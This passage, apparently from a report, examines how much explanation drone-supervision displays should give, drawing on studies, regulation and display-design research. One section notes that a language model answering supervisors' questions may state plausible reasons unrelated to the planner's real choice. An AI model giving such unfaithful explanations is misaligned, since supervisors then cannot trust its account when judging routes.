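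The navigators understood the system better with more detail, but took longer when that detail included the system's reasoning. A controller who asks for less detail may therefore be right that they can't spare the time, even if more would help them understand. ARTIMATION's ratings, interviews and brain measurements can't settle how much to show people in a particular job. To find out, researchers would have to give the same professionals each display, include some wrong advice, and count both the errors they caught and the other traffic they neglected.

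### What simulators leave out

Problems are far more frequent in a simulator session than in a normal shift. Zou's participants met four planner failures in 40 minutes of measured runs. In the ARTIMATION study, every scenario contained a conflict, and resolving it was the participants' only task. People who expect a problem every few minutes are more alert than a supervisor in the sixth hour of an uneventful day.

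This could distort the findings about detail in either direction. A supervisor on a quiet shift has more time to read than a participant in a busy five-minute run. But Zou's participants had just finished ten training runs, while a supervisor who has approved hundreds of good routes may have stopped opening the extra panels and forgotten how to read them by the time a failure happens.

The simulated traffic was also easier to predict than real traffic. Zou acknowledges that emergency helicopters and small aircraft flying by sight may be less predictable in practice than they were in the experiment. This matters for the closest point of approach, the forecast that people relied on most. People had to click on the cross to see estimates of its uncertainty, because the map showed all forecasts as equally definite, including those that were likely to change.

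Rare failures are especially hard to study. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous route without warning once in every 500 hours of supervision. If sixteen people each spend three hours in a simulator, they supervise for 48 hours in total, and the whole group would see about 0.1 such failures on average. Researchers therefore have to make failures much more common, and participants then learn to expect them.

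Researchers could instead run long, quiet sessions with a single unannounced failure near the end, but each participant would then provide only one result. If 12 of 16 people caught the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent, too wide a range to choose between two displays. A useful comparison would need far more people, and Cartocci and colleagues note that working controllers are notoriously hard to recruit.

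## What operators say they want, and what deployed services show

A company designing a supervisor's screen can ask the people who might use it what they want to see. These people know the work, but if they have never used the display, they can only guess how it would affect them.

### What 24 operators asked for

Zou and Borst surveyed 12 licensed air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts, such as engineers and company pilots, from Europe and China. They published the results online in September 2025 and in print in 2026. Participants imagined supervising software that routes drones around crewed aircraft near Rotterdam The Hague Airport. There were three scenarios:

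- **Simple:** a drone carries emergency supplies from a hospital in Rotterdam to one in Delft, and has to pass a runway where a crewed aircraft is about to land.
- **Failure:** the drone has the same mission, but the planner can't find a route.
- **Complex:** several drones of different types, on different missions, need to cross the approach to the runway.

Participants read written descriptions of 20 pieces of information and rated each from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). They then rated 14 display designs, shown as pictures, for the simple and complex scenarios.

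Both groups gave higher ratings to operational information, such as the route and its expected outcome, than to the planner's workings. To test this, Zou and Borst ranked the people in each group by the size of the gap between their two average ratings, with 1 for the smallest gap. The ranks of 12 controllers add up to 78, and the gaps in favour of operational information accounted for 74 of that total. The effect size is therefore

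(74 − 4) ÷ 78 = 0.897

where 1 would mean that everyone leaned the same way. The drone experts' figure was 0.909, and both results were statistically significant (p < 0.01). At most two people in each group can have rated the planner's workings higher. But this measure shows how widely people agreed, and a small preference that nearly everyone shares would also score close to 1.

One controller wanted to know why the system had chosen a route and what its disadvantages were, but saw no use in knowing how the system had found it. A drone expert wanted objective figures for checking the proposal. Another suggested a simple table comparing the old route with the new one.

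Overall, the ratings didn't differ significantly between drone experts and air traffic controllers, but their comments suggest they think about danger differently. Drone experts liked seeing the probability that a drone would come too close to an aircraft. One controller said that air traffic control doesn't work with probabilities, and another would increase the distance first, whatever the probability. Controllers cared more about where the conflict would happen and how small the gap would be.

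However, a fixed distance doesn't cover every risk from a drone. According to an article from CANSO, a trade body for air traffic control providers, the risk can be higher on the ground than in the air, for example when a drone flies over a busy highway. A controller who sees only the distance to other aircraft might not understand why a drone is avoiding the highway.

Participants also grouped the information, and both professions tended to put the planner's goals with its cost values and search process. Zou and Borst's scheme instead classes the goal as operational information. Supervisors may therefore expect a planner's priorities next to the scores that depend on them, which would make sense for a planner that weighs delay against risk.

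### How far the scenarios changed the ratings

The planner's workings seemed more useful to participants after a failure and less useful in complex traffic, but the statistical support is narrower than the summary suggests. When controllers rated the written descriptions, they valued the workings significantly less in complex traffic than in a failure, but neither rating differed significantly from their rating for the simple scenario. The drone experts' ratings of the descriptions did not differ significantly between conditions.

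The questionnaire's wording may also have influenced the answers. The description of the complex scenario said that complexity might affect participants' needs "in the light of 'information overload'", and the failure scenario included the question of why the system had failed. Participants may already have wanted less detail in the complex scenario and more in the failure scenario, but the wording reminded them of reasons to.

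People's behavior in Zou's airport simulator supports the result for failures better than the result for busy traffic. A planner failure changed what they looked at, but doubling the number of drones had no significant effect. Busy traffic may reduce people's interest in detail less than they expect, or the simulator's 16 drones may have been too few to reduce it.

Some participants changed their ratings after seeing the still pictures. Controllers rated the information less useful than before in the simple scenario and more useful in the complex one, perhaps because they could see how the designs would fit on one screen. Drone experts rated it less useful in both, probably because of clutter. A working display could change the ratings again.

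This matters most for workload. More than half of the participants expected that the additional workload would not be very high, but none of them had used the displays with moving traffic. Zou and Borst warn against reading much into this result.

### Who decides when the detail appears

Participants disagreed about when the display should show each item. Controllers generally preferred to click on an aircraft or point at it, as they do on a radar screen. Drone experts tended to prefer switching information on for the whole map, or having the system show it automatically.

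More than 25 per cent of the 12 controllers, so at least four, would never show the planner's inner workings. Yet the controllers as a group rated those workings as more useful in a failure than in complex traffic. Permanently hiding them would keep the screen uncluttered in normal operation, but the supervisor would not have them when the planner failed.

The information people need also depends on what they can do about a problem. More than half of the controllers and more than half of the drone experts ranked direct control of a drone first, ahead of closing airspace or adding points that the route must pass through. As traffic became more complex, controllers moved towards closing airspace, while drone experts preferred to steer. *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Janisch, 2026) presents an interface that gives airport tower controllers both options. A controller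 who closes a square of airspace mainly needs to know where the conflict will be, while someone who steers the drone also needs to know how far it can fly in the current wind.

### What supervisors of working services do

Each Flytrex pilot watches up to 10 drones. Flytrex's pilots and Wing's supervisors step in when there is a problem but don't approve each route, though the details about Wing date from 2022 and may have changed. In this kind of job, an explanation often appears after the drone has started following its plan, so the supervisor is deciding whether to interrupt it.

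The proposed US rule for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight would give supervisors a similarly indirect role. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), flight coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling the aircraft directly. Industry groups and many operators objected that this emphasis on automation and simplified interfaces would effectively rule out manual control. The rule could also leave supervisors without the option that most of Zou and Borst's participants ranked first.

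If a coordinator can only send a drone home, hold it or let it continue, a useful explanation helps them choose among those three commands. For example, they would need to know that the battery allows four more minutes of holding, but not which routes the planner rejected.

The FAA would judge case by case whether one person may oversee several drones, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The number of drones per person could therefore depend on the display and the type of flight. Automated services would also check that drones keep to their flight plans, but these checks would miss a drone that follows a bad plan exactly.

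### Who has to give way

In January 2026, the FAA reopened comments on a proposed rule that would add a reason for detours that a map doesn't show. The rule would give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft except in listed cases, which include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, and flights over the most densely populated areas. AVweb reports that some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones.

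The helicopter near the parcel drone is landing at a hospital, so the drone would have to yield even if the helicopter weren't broadcasting. Over open country, the same helicopter might have to yield to the drone. With the words "drone must give way" on the screen, the supervisor could see in about a second which rule applies.

An aircraft that doesn't broadcast may also be missing from the supervisor's traffic feed, so when a drone turns away from an empty patch of map, the supervisor can't assume that nothing is there. The display would need to show what detected the aircraft, such as the drone's own camera, so that the supervisor knows where to check.

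The rule was not final in early December 2026. President Trump had ordered the FAA to publish it within 240 days, or by 1 February, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026). A long government shutdown and the reopened comment period delayed it. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said in July that the final version would be very close to the public proposal. Companies can therefore plan around the proposal, though the government chose to reconsider parts of it, including the details of right of way.

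### European guidance on how much to explain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more specific advice on explanations in the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA asks developers to decide which of a system's outputs need explaining. The explanation should let the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of content, shown here with examples for the parcel drone.

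| Suggested content | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver soon while staying clear of other aircraft |
| Assumptions and context used in training | The training covered winds of up to 25 miles an hour |
| Usual way of reasoning | Distance from aircraft counts for more than battery use |
| Elements of the situation | A helicopter is approaching the hospital |
| Trade-offs | One minute's delay in return for half a mile of separation |
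| Sources of the data | The helicopter's own broadcast |

The source of the data may be the most useful item for a supervisor who suspects a sensor error. Reading all six lines of the table would take 18 seconds at three seconds a line. EASA presents the list as examples and doesn't ask developers to show all six items at once.

EASA describes much the same trade-off as the research does. A detailed explanation may help the user understand but takes effort to process, while a very short one may leave them confused. EASA says developers should decide how much detail to give based on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust. Explanations should be concise when time is short and can be fuller when the workload is low, with more detail available on request.

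The advice on trust is less convincing. EASA notes that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while users with low trust may ask for more. If designers set the level of detail this way, supervisors who trust the planner too much would see the least of the information that could change their minds. It would be better to base the level of detail on how reliable the planner is in the current conditions.

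EASA advises giving information before an action that affects the operation, such as when software lowers an aircraft's landing gear, which changes how the aircraft flies. Training also counts as a kind of explanation, because people can later use what they learned to interpret the system. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation and no benefit from one, and suggests explaining afterwards.

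Waiting until after a detour to explain it makes sense when the drone is right. But if the helicopter is a sensor error, the explanation comes too late to save the battery. A short statement of the reason and its source could still help the supervisor in time, and the full explanation could come later.

EASA also advises that, in abnormal situations where people and AI systems work closely together, the system should identify the problem, its root cause, the proposed solution and the likely consequences. It should distinguish between a function that has stopped working, one that works but gives inappropriate results, and one that could work but depends on unreliable information. After a planner failure, a supervisor could use that distinction to decide whether to replace the planner's route or check its data first. The software can only make the distinction if it detects that something is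 wrong.

### Which supervisors the guidance covers

The second issue gives detailed guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. If a person on the ground manages several drones, it places the system in a higher category of automation, where the person steps in only when necessary. It gives little guidance for that category beyond stating that the user will need an appropriate level of explanation to override a decision.

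The third issue, which EASA proposed in June 2026, extends the guidance to this category. It also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and operations in which the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The guidance on machine learning may not apply to a company that uses a conventional planner such as A*, even though its supervisors face the same choices.

EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it describes on its website as a response to the EU AI Act. According to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, it planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed both the specifications and the third issue as proposals. In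 the same paper, it asks that explanations suit the safety and operational context, and suggests that regulators consider whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It would not be realistic to expect a supervisor of ten drones to read a page about each.

### The AI Act's demand for effective oversight

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. It does not specify how much explanation this takes or when a display should show it.

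Article 14 applies to aviation indirectly. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few articles apply directly to one group of products that other EU laws already regulate. These include Article 108, which amends EU aviation law, but not Article 14. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*, new aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The practical requirements for drone supervisors will therefore depend largely on EASA's final rules.

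The Act's own requirements for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that the EU had agreed on 29 June to postpone them. The change took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

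Lawyers and researchers have questioned whether it is useful to require awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments on choosing plans support this concern. Telling people to take their time and check the display didn't make their decisions more accurate, so supervisors could still approve bad routes even with a warning on every screen.

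*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to check whether oversight is effective. For a drone service, a regulator could insert some wrong routes into a simulated shift and count how many the supervisors catch. Unlike a checklist of what the screen contains, this would test the display, the training and the number of drones together.

### What incident records would need to contain

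The evidence on how detailed explanations should be comes from laboratory, simulator and questionnaire studies, none of which measured whether a more detailed display led to fewer bad flights in a working service. The accounts of Flytrex and Wing describe what supervisors do, but they don't compare displays or count missed errors.

Investigators could work out whether route information played a part in an incident if the operator had kept the right records. They would need to know what was on the screen, which panels the supervisor had opened, how many other drones needed attention and what data the planner had used. Without the screen record, they couldn't tell whether the supervisor had missed a warning in a crowded display or had never received one. The final US rule will require record-keeping and information-sharing, according to FedScoop, but investigators couldn't answer these questions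 from a log of the drone's position alone.

Even with good records, it would take a long time to detect a difference between displays. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is bad and a company flies 100,000 deliveries with each of two displays (these figures are invented). Supervisors would see about 10 bad plans with each display. If they caught six with one and eight with the other, that would be weak evidence that the second display is better, because two equally good displays that each catch 70 per cent of bad plans would differ by at least two about 46 per cent of the time.

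Companies could collect more cases by sharing their records, but there are few companies to do so. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with a Part 135 certificate, which covers carrying goods for payment. They would also have to look beyond incidents, because when a supervisor approves a needlessly risky route, the flight usually ends safely and is recorded as a normal delivery. To find these cases, someone would have to review a random sample of ordinary flights and judge whether the supervisor should have stepped in.

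## Ways to design the display so that detail costs less

A supervisor can take one second or ten to read the same fact, depending on how the screen presents it, so designers can make detail quicker to read without removing any. Suppose a drone flying at 60 metres is about to climb to 90 to clear a crane. The screen could print the two heights beside the drone, draw the climb from the side, show the scene in three dimensions or play an animation. These forms contain much the same information, but each makes some judgements easy and others hard.

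| Form | Easier to judge | Harder to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Map from above, with heights as numbers | Direction, distance over the ground, whether routes cross | Whether a climb will be high enough in time |
| Profile from the side | Height above an obstacle, where a climb starts and how steep it is | Turns, and anything beside the route |
| Perspective view | The general layout of buildings and land | Exact distances and heights |
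| Animation | The order of events | How one moment compares with another |

### Height, time and uncertainty

Suppose a drone is 600 metres from a crane that is 75 metres tall. The drone flies at 12 metres a second and climbs at 2. It will reach the crane in 50 seconds and needs 15 seconds to climb high enough, so it has to start climbing within 35 seconds. A supervisor with a map and two numbers would have to work this out. On a side-on profile, they can see whether the planned path clears the crane, and a mark on the path can show the last point where the climb can begin.

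Merwin and Wickens (1996), in *Evaluation of Perspective and Coplanar Cockpit Displays of Traffic Information*, explain that a map shows an aircraft's position as a place on the screen but its height as a number, so people find it difficult to combine the two, or to tell from changing digits how fast the aircraft is climbing. They also review experiments from 1980 in which pilots judged whether another aircraft would pass in front of them or behind. Lines showing predicted positions helped, especially if they curved when an aircraft was turning. Trails of dots showing past positions didn't help, although pilots wanted them if nothing else on the display showed how sharply an aircraft was turning.

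Forecasts also need a visible margin of error. If the drone might fly 4 metres lower than planned and the crane might be 5 metres taller than recorded, the 15-metre gap could be only 6 metres. Shaded bands around the route and the top of the crane would show how close the two could come, which the label "15 m clearance" does not. In a 1983 experiment that Merwin and Wickens describe, pilots avoided setting off a collision alert 90 per cent of the time with accurate predictions, 78 per cent with no predictions and 76 per cent with predictions disturbed by sensor noise. A forecast based on poor data may therefore be no better than none.

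### Flat maps and three-dimensional views

A perspective view shows the scene from above and to one side, usually looking down at 25 to 45 degrees, according to Smallman, St. John and Cowen (2002), in *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control*. This mixes height with distance. If the view looks down at 30 degrees, and one ignores the shrinking of distant objects, a point's position up the screen is

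height × cos 30° + distance away × sin 30°

A 30-metre climb and level flight to a point 52 metres farther away both move the drone up the screen by 26 units. A shadow on the ground under the drone would let the supervisor tell the two apart. People who tried a three-dimensional map for guiding a drone in *IGUANA* (2025) liked it but asked for this kind of shadow and a separate way to set the height. In *Visualization Task Performance with 2D, 3D, and Combination Displays*, Tory, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2006) found that three-dimensional displays with cues such as shadows can work very well for judging approximate positions, but mostly not for precise ones.

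The choice of view therefore depends on the task. Smallman and colleagues showed people a seven-by-nine-mile piece of land. A perspective view made them faster at picking out what someone on the ground would see, while a flat contour map made them more accurate at judging which of two places was higher. In a harder task, people had to place a chain of antennas across the land where an enemy couldn't see any of them. They did better with the flat map, probably because they spent most of their time on exact positions. But when they only had to choose the best of three routes, they were much faster with the perspective view.

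The researchers recommend using a perspective view to get oriented and a flat view to carry out the task. People did best with both views side by side, but the margin was small, perhaps because they had to find their place again each time they looked from one to the other. A drone supervisor does both kinds of task. Deciding whether to fly over the crane or around it is like choosing a route, while checking a 15-metre gap is more like placing an antenna.

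A map with a side-on profile is the strongest alternative to a perspective view for checking the gap. Merwin and Wickens split 30 pilots evenly among this display and two perspective views, and had each pilot fly 60 manoeuvres around other aircraft. Pilots with the map and profile did as well as or better than the other two groups on every measure. Earlier studies had favoured perspective views, but had compared them only with a map that gave height as a number. Wickens and Alexander (2004), in *3D Navigation and Integrated Hazard Display in Advanced Avionics*, later asked 12 pilots to estimate other aircraft's positions from still images. The pilots again made better vertical judgements with the map and profile than with the three-dimensional view.

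A profile also has drawbacks. The supervisor has to look back and forth to match each aircraft on the map to the same aircraft in the profile, which gets harder as traffic grows. The form of a display may also influence what people do. Merwin and Wickens's pilots tended to avoid traffic by climbing or descending, and those with the profile did so most. In an earlier experiment with a map alone, pilots nearly always turned instead. A drone supervisor with only a map might likewise think of sending the drone round the crane and overlook the shorter route above it. But pilots in the 1983 experiment made more vertical manoeuvres when they had less time, even though they used a map.

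### People like realistic displays that serve them worse

Users often tell designers they want more realism. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, argue that this preference comes from a misunderstanding of how vision works. The brain samples little of a scene and guesses the rest, sometimes wrongly. For example, people systematically underestimate distances towards the back of a perspective view. But seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, so people expect a lifelike picture to be easy to understand.

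In research for the US Navy, users preferred miniature three-dimensional ships and aircraft to abstract military symbols, but identified the symbols better. Real aircraft look alike, whereas the designers of the symbols had made them easy to tell apart. *Naïve Realism* (2011) reports that many evaluations of other displays have found the same thing, and that added realism often made performance worse.

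In experiments by Smallman and St. John, people watching a busy display noticed some changes hardly more often than chance would predict, and were overconfident about their ability to spot them. The most useful result for supervisors is that a plain table of important changes cut response times by as much as 80 per cent and stopped people missing any. People did worse with an instant replay than with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones, although many participants and experts had expected it to help. The figures come from a short article summarising the researchers' own experiments, so they need support from other groups. But replay should cause the same problem on any screen where events continue while it plays.

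Air taxi passengers also have clear preferences about path displays. Colley, Meinhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Come Fly With Me*, showed 99 people in the United States videos of a simulated flight over New York. Each person saw one version with no path and seven with different visualisations:

- arrows at points where the taxi would turn, with the distance to each
- a small map like a car's navigation system
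- an arrow floating ahead of the taxi
- pins along the route
- brackets to fly through
- a continuous line of chevrons
- a tunnel around the route

The chevron line did best on most measures, though people thought the tunnel looked better. With the line, people's workload was lowest and they rated the flight's predictability at 4.30, compared with 2.71 with no path. In a second study, 24 people took the same kind of flight in virtual reality, and the line again raised trust and predictability. They looked at the line more when other air taxis were flying nearby.

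The line did not improve the combined score for self-rated situation awareness in either study, but that score is hard to interpret. In the first study, participants' "understanding" was lowest with the chevron line and highest with no path, although they found the line the most predictable. In the second, other traffic raised both workload and "understanding". Both results would make more sense if the researchers had mixed up the labels for understanding and demand, in which case the combined scores would also be wrong.

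Passengers also have nothing to approve, and neither study included a sudden change of route, an emergency or real risk. Colley and colleagues give designers a reason to draw a route as a continuous line instead of scattered markers, but they didn't test whether people would notice if the line led into an obstacle such as a crane.

### Labels, grouped evidence and regions

A label such as "Crane ahead: climbing to 90 m" puts the event and the drone's response next to the drone, so the supervisor doesn't have to find the right panel or match colours. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang introduced such labels after students had trouble reading longer explanations quickly. Their main study provided some support for brief explanations, though the groups were small. However, a label like this presents the software's assessment as fact and doesn't show whether the drone detected the crane or found it on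 an old list.

Grouping the evidence in one box can help with that check by reducing the searching a supervisor has to do. The box might hold the crane's recorded height, the source of the record and a live picture from the drone. A live picture is a more independent check than the still frames in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's box.

Designers also have to decide whether to group information by vehicle or show the whole fleet together. In *Developing and testing two interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider (SDSP) tools*, Feldman, Martin and colleagues had 16 people check the risks of planned drone flights on two NASA prototypes. One was a dashboard with every drone's alerts, and the other had a pop-out box with all the risks for one drone at a time. Average scores on simple questions were almost the same, at 91 and 93 per cent. In one scenario, though, people using the box were better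 at finding where on a route an obstacle was, while people using the dashboard were better at finding which drones would fly over people. Only about eight people used each prototype in that scenario, so these differences could be due to chance. They are plausible, though, because the box spreads information about the fleet across separate views.

Drawing a constraint as a region, as ecological interface design recommends, saves the supervisor a calculation. Zou and Borst outlined a drone's range, drew a ring around each crewed aircraft, and showed an approved flight area as a corridor. They also drew the wind, but operators rated it the least useful of the constraints. They suggest marking where the wind would stop a particular drone from flying, because a wind arrow leaves the supervisor to work out the wind's effect.

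A region marked on a flat map doesn't show which heights are blocked. For example, a crane might block a drone flying at 60 metres but not one at 90, so a single red circle would be wrong for one of them. The circle could apply only to the selected drone's planned height, but a supervisor might then assume it applies to the other drones too. A profile, which plots height along a route, avoids this problem but only for one route at a time.

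### Detail on request

According to Zou and Borst, Springer and Whittaker (2020) recommend progressive disclosure, or detail on request, for explaining algorithms, and found that people's preferences about detail can change once they have used a system.

Showing detail only on request helps most when people rarely need it. Participants in Zou's airport simulator hardly ever opened the replay of the planner's search, so showing it all the time would have cluttered the map with little benefit. But each request takes time. In Feldman and colleagues' study, people could count all the alerts on the dashboard without clicking, but with the pop-out boxes they had to click at least six times and remember what they had seen in each box. Some complained of too much clicking.

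Asking for detail can also hide other information. When people selected an alert on the dashboard, its icon turned from red or yellow to blue, and they left it out when counting alerts. Outlining the selected icon instead of changing its color would have fixed this.

A harder problem is that a supervisor has to suspect something before asking for more detail. If the list shows a crane at 75 metres but builders have since extended it to 95, a drone's planned height of 90 metres looks safe. The supervisor then has no reason to make the one click that would bring up evidence of the danger.

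### Detail that the software decides to show

The display can show detail automatically when something triggers it, as low confidence did in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's system. For example, if 20 of 1,000 plans are bad and the planner has low confidence in 100 plans, including 12 of the bad ones, supervisors have 90 per cent fewer explanations to read but get none for the other eight bad plans. Worse, they may come to assume that a plan without an explanation is safe.

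When a drone in that system confidently reported mist that wasn't there, only two of the seven people with drone experience detected the error, though all seven confirmed that the other drone had found a real person. This doesn't prove that the missing detail was to blame, because the experts also struggled in the clip that included it. But it does show that the trigger can fail when the system is confident and wrong. The trigger would also miss the extended crane, because a planner that treats its list as correct would register no uncertainty.

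Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest that the amount of detail should also depend on the possible harm. They would give a fuller explanation for a decision to track a possible victim than for one to fly lower in mist. For a delivery drone, it might be useful to show more detail when two sources disagree, such as when a camera measures the crane as taller than its recorded height. That would catch the extended crane, but not an error that both sources share.

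Opening detail automatically is easier to justify when the trigger is a failure. People in Zou's simulator wanted to see the battery limits and the routes the planner had explored mostly after a failure, so the software could show these then, though only for failures it detects.

Other adaptive displays change the amount of detail according to how busy the supervisor seems. Hussein and colleagues describe adaptive automation that left people with more spare attention, which gives this approach some support. But the results for ship navigators in complex traffic and students under time pressure suggest that detail can still help at busy moments, so removing it then could do harm.

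A display that changes by itself can also disorient people. Early versions of *FleetScape*, the mixed-reality table for supervising drones, automatically centred, rotated and zoomed the scene when a pilot selected a drone, then followed it. Pilots could take control of that drone more quickly, but they reported losing sight of the wider mission. The designers replaced these automatic movements with a gentler zoom and added a flat map that stayed still. An adaptive display should therefore keep the main map still and make its changes in a side panel.

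### Questions in plain language

With a language model, a supervisor could ask, "Why not go west of the crane?" It is safest for the model to turn the question into a request to the planner, which computes the western route and returns the figures. The model then puts them into a sentence, such as "It is 400 metres longer and would leave too little battery." If the model answered without querying the planner, it could give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the planner's choice of route.

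In the 2026 *Why2Speak* test, fewer than half of the language model's stated reasons were correct. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gave a language model the narrower task of naming the parts of a reward function, and an engineer can check its answers before any flight. Neither result shows whether supervisors who can ask questions catch more bad routes.

Speed is another limit. If the supervisor takes five seconds to type the question and six to read the answer, and the planner needs nine seconds, as the fast wheelchair-routing software did, the exchange lasts 20 seconds. In that time the drone flies 240 metres and uses up more than half of the 35 seconds it has before it must start climbing. Questions would be more practical before take-off, while a drone is hovering or in a review afterwards. As with any detail shown on request, the supervisor also has to suspect a problem before asking.

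### Replay after the mission

Replaying a flight after landing avoids the main fault that Smallman and St. John found in instant replay, which is that supervisors can miss new events while watching old ones. Reviewing several flights together could also show supervisors that a planner always climbs late, which they might not notice from single flights.

A list of the moments when the plan changed, each with a still picture, may be quicker to study than a replay of the whole flight. The same article cites research in which animations were little better than still pictures at helping people understand a sequence of events. Replay also comes too late to help during the flight, and a reviewer who knows how the flight ended may think the right choice was more obvious than it was. Reviewing ordinary flights as well as the ones that went wrong would reduce that problem.

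### A display for the climb over the crane

When one drone is in view, a label reading "Crane ahead: climbing to 90 m" appears beside it as soon as the planner selects a climb. The map shows the route as a continuous line and marks the crane. A small profile opens below the map and shows the climb, the crane, the legal ceiling of about 122 metres, the margins of error and the last point where the climb can start. The supervisor can check the gap by eye in a few seconds.

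One click on the crane shows a live camera picture and the source of the crane's recorded height. One click on the route shows the arrival time, the battery left on landing and the same figures for the best route round the crane. If the height measured by the camera differs from the height in the list, the crane's details open automatically. The planner's search stays hidden until the review after the flight.

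Now suppose the crane is 110 metres tall. With a 15-metre gap the drone would have to fly at 125 metres, which is above the ceiling. The airspace to the east is closed, and the battery won't cover the way round to the west. The label blinks and changes to "No safe route: holding". The panel replaces the profile with one line for each option:

- Over: 3 m above the ceiling
- East: closed airspace
- West: not enough battery

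The time left to decide appears below them. If the drone has 32 per cent of its battery left, needs 20 per cent to get home and uses 2 per cent a minute while hovering, the supervisor has six minutes. The supervisor can choose "return" or "keep holding", and the software announces any new route it finds. Users of the NASA prototype with editable routes complained of dragging a path around at random until the software accepted it. The three lines would reduce that guesswork by showing which limits would have to change.

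Reading full explanations for six drones, at nine seconds each, would take 54 seconds, which is longer than a drone needs to reach the crane. Reading their labels, at two seconds each, would take 12 seconds. The display therefore shows a label for every drone and opens the profile only for the one the supervisor selects. A list beside the map shows all six drones, with the most urgent first, and a short table records recent changes of plan. If three drones are climbing over the same crane, they share one label. The map doesn't move when the supervisor selects a drone, and alerts keep their colour when selected.

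| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Short label beside the drone | Some evidence, from small groups watching recordings |
| Continuous line for the route | Evidence from passengers' ratings only |
| Profile for checking height | Good evidence from pilots, but none from drone supervisors |
| Margins of error in the profile | Judgement, with indirect support from experiments on uncertainty |
| Source and camera picture one click away | Judgement |
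| Details open when camera and list disagree | Judgement |
| Planner's search hidden during flight | Evidence from one simulator study |
| Blinking label when no safe route exists | Some evidence, from seven people with drone experience |
| One line for each blocked option | Judgement, based on users' complaints |
| Full detail only for the selected drone | Judgement; *FleetScape* used it but did not test it separately |
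| Table of recent changes | Good results on naval displays, from one research group |
| One label for several drones | Judgement |

The riskiest of these choices is leaving the camera picture one click away, because the extended crane would trigger no warning if the drone's software misjudged its height too. A company could test this by simulating a shift with six drones and such a crane. Half of the supervisors would see the picture automatically at every climb, and the other half would have to click for it. The company should count how many in each group stop the drone, and how many miss a problem with one of the other five.
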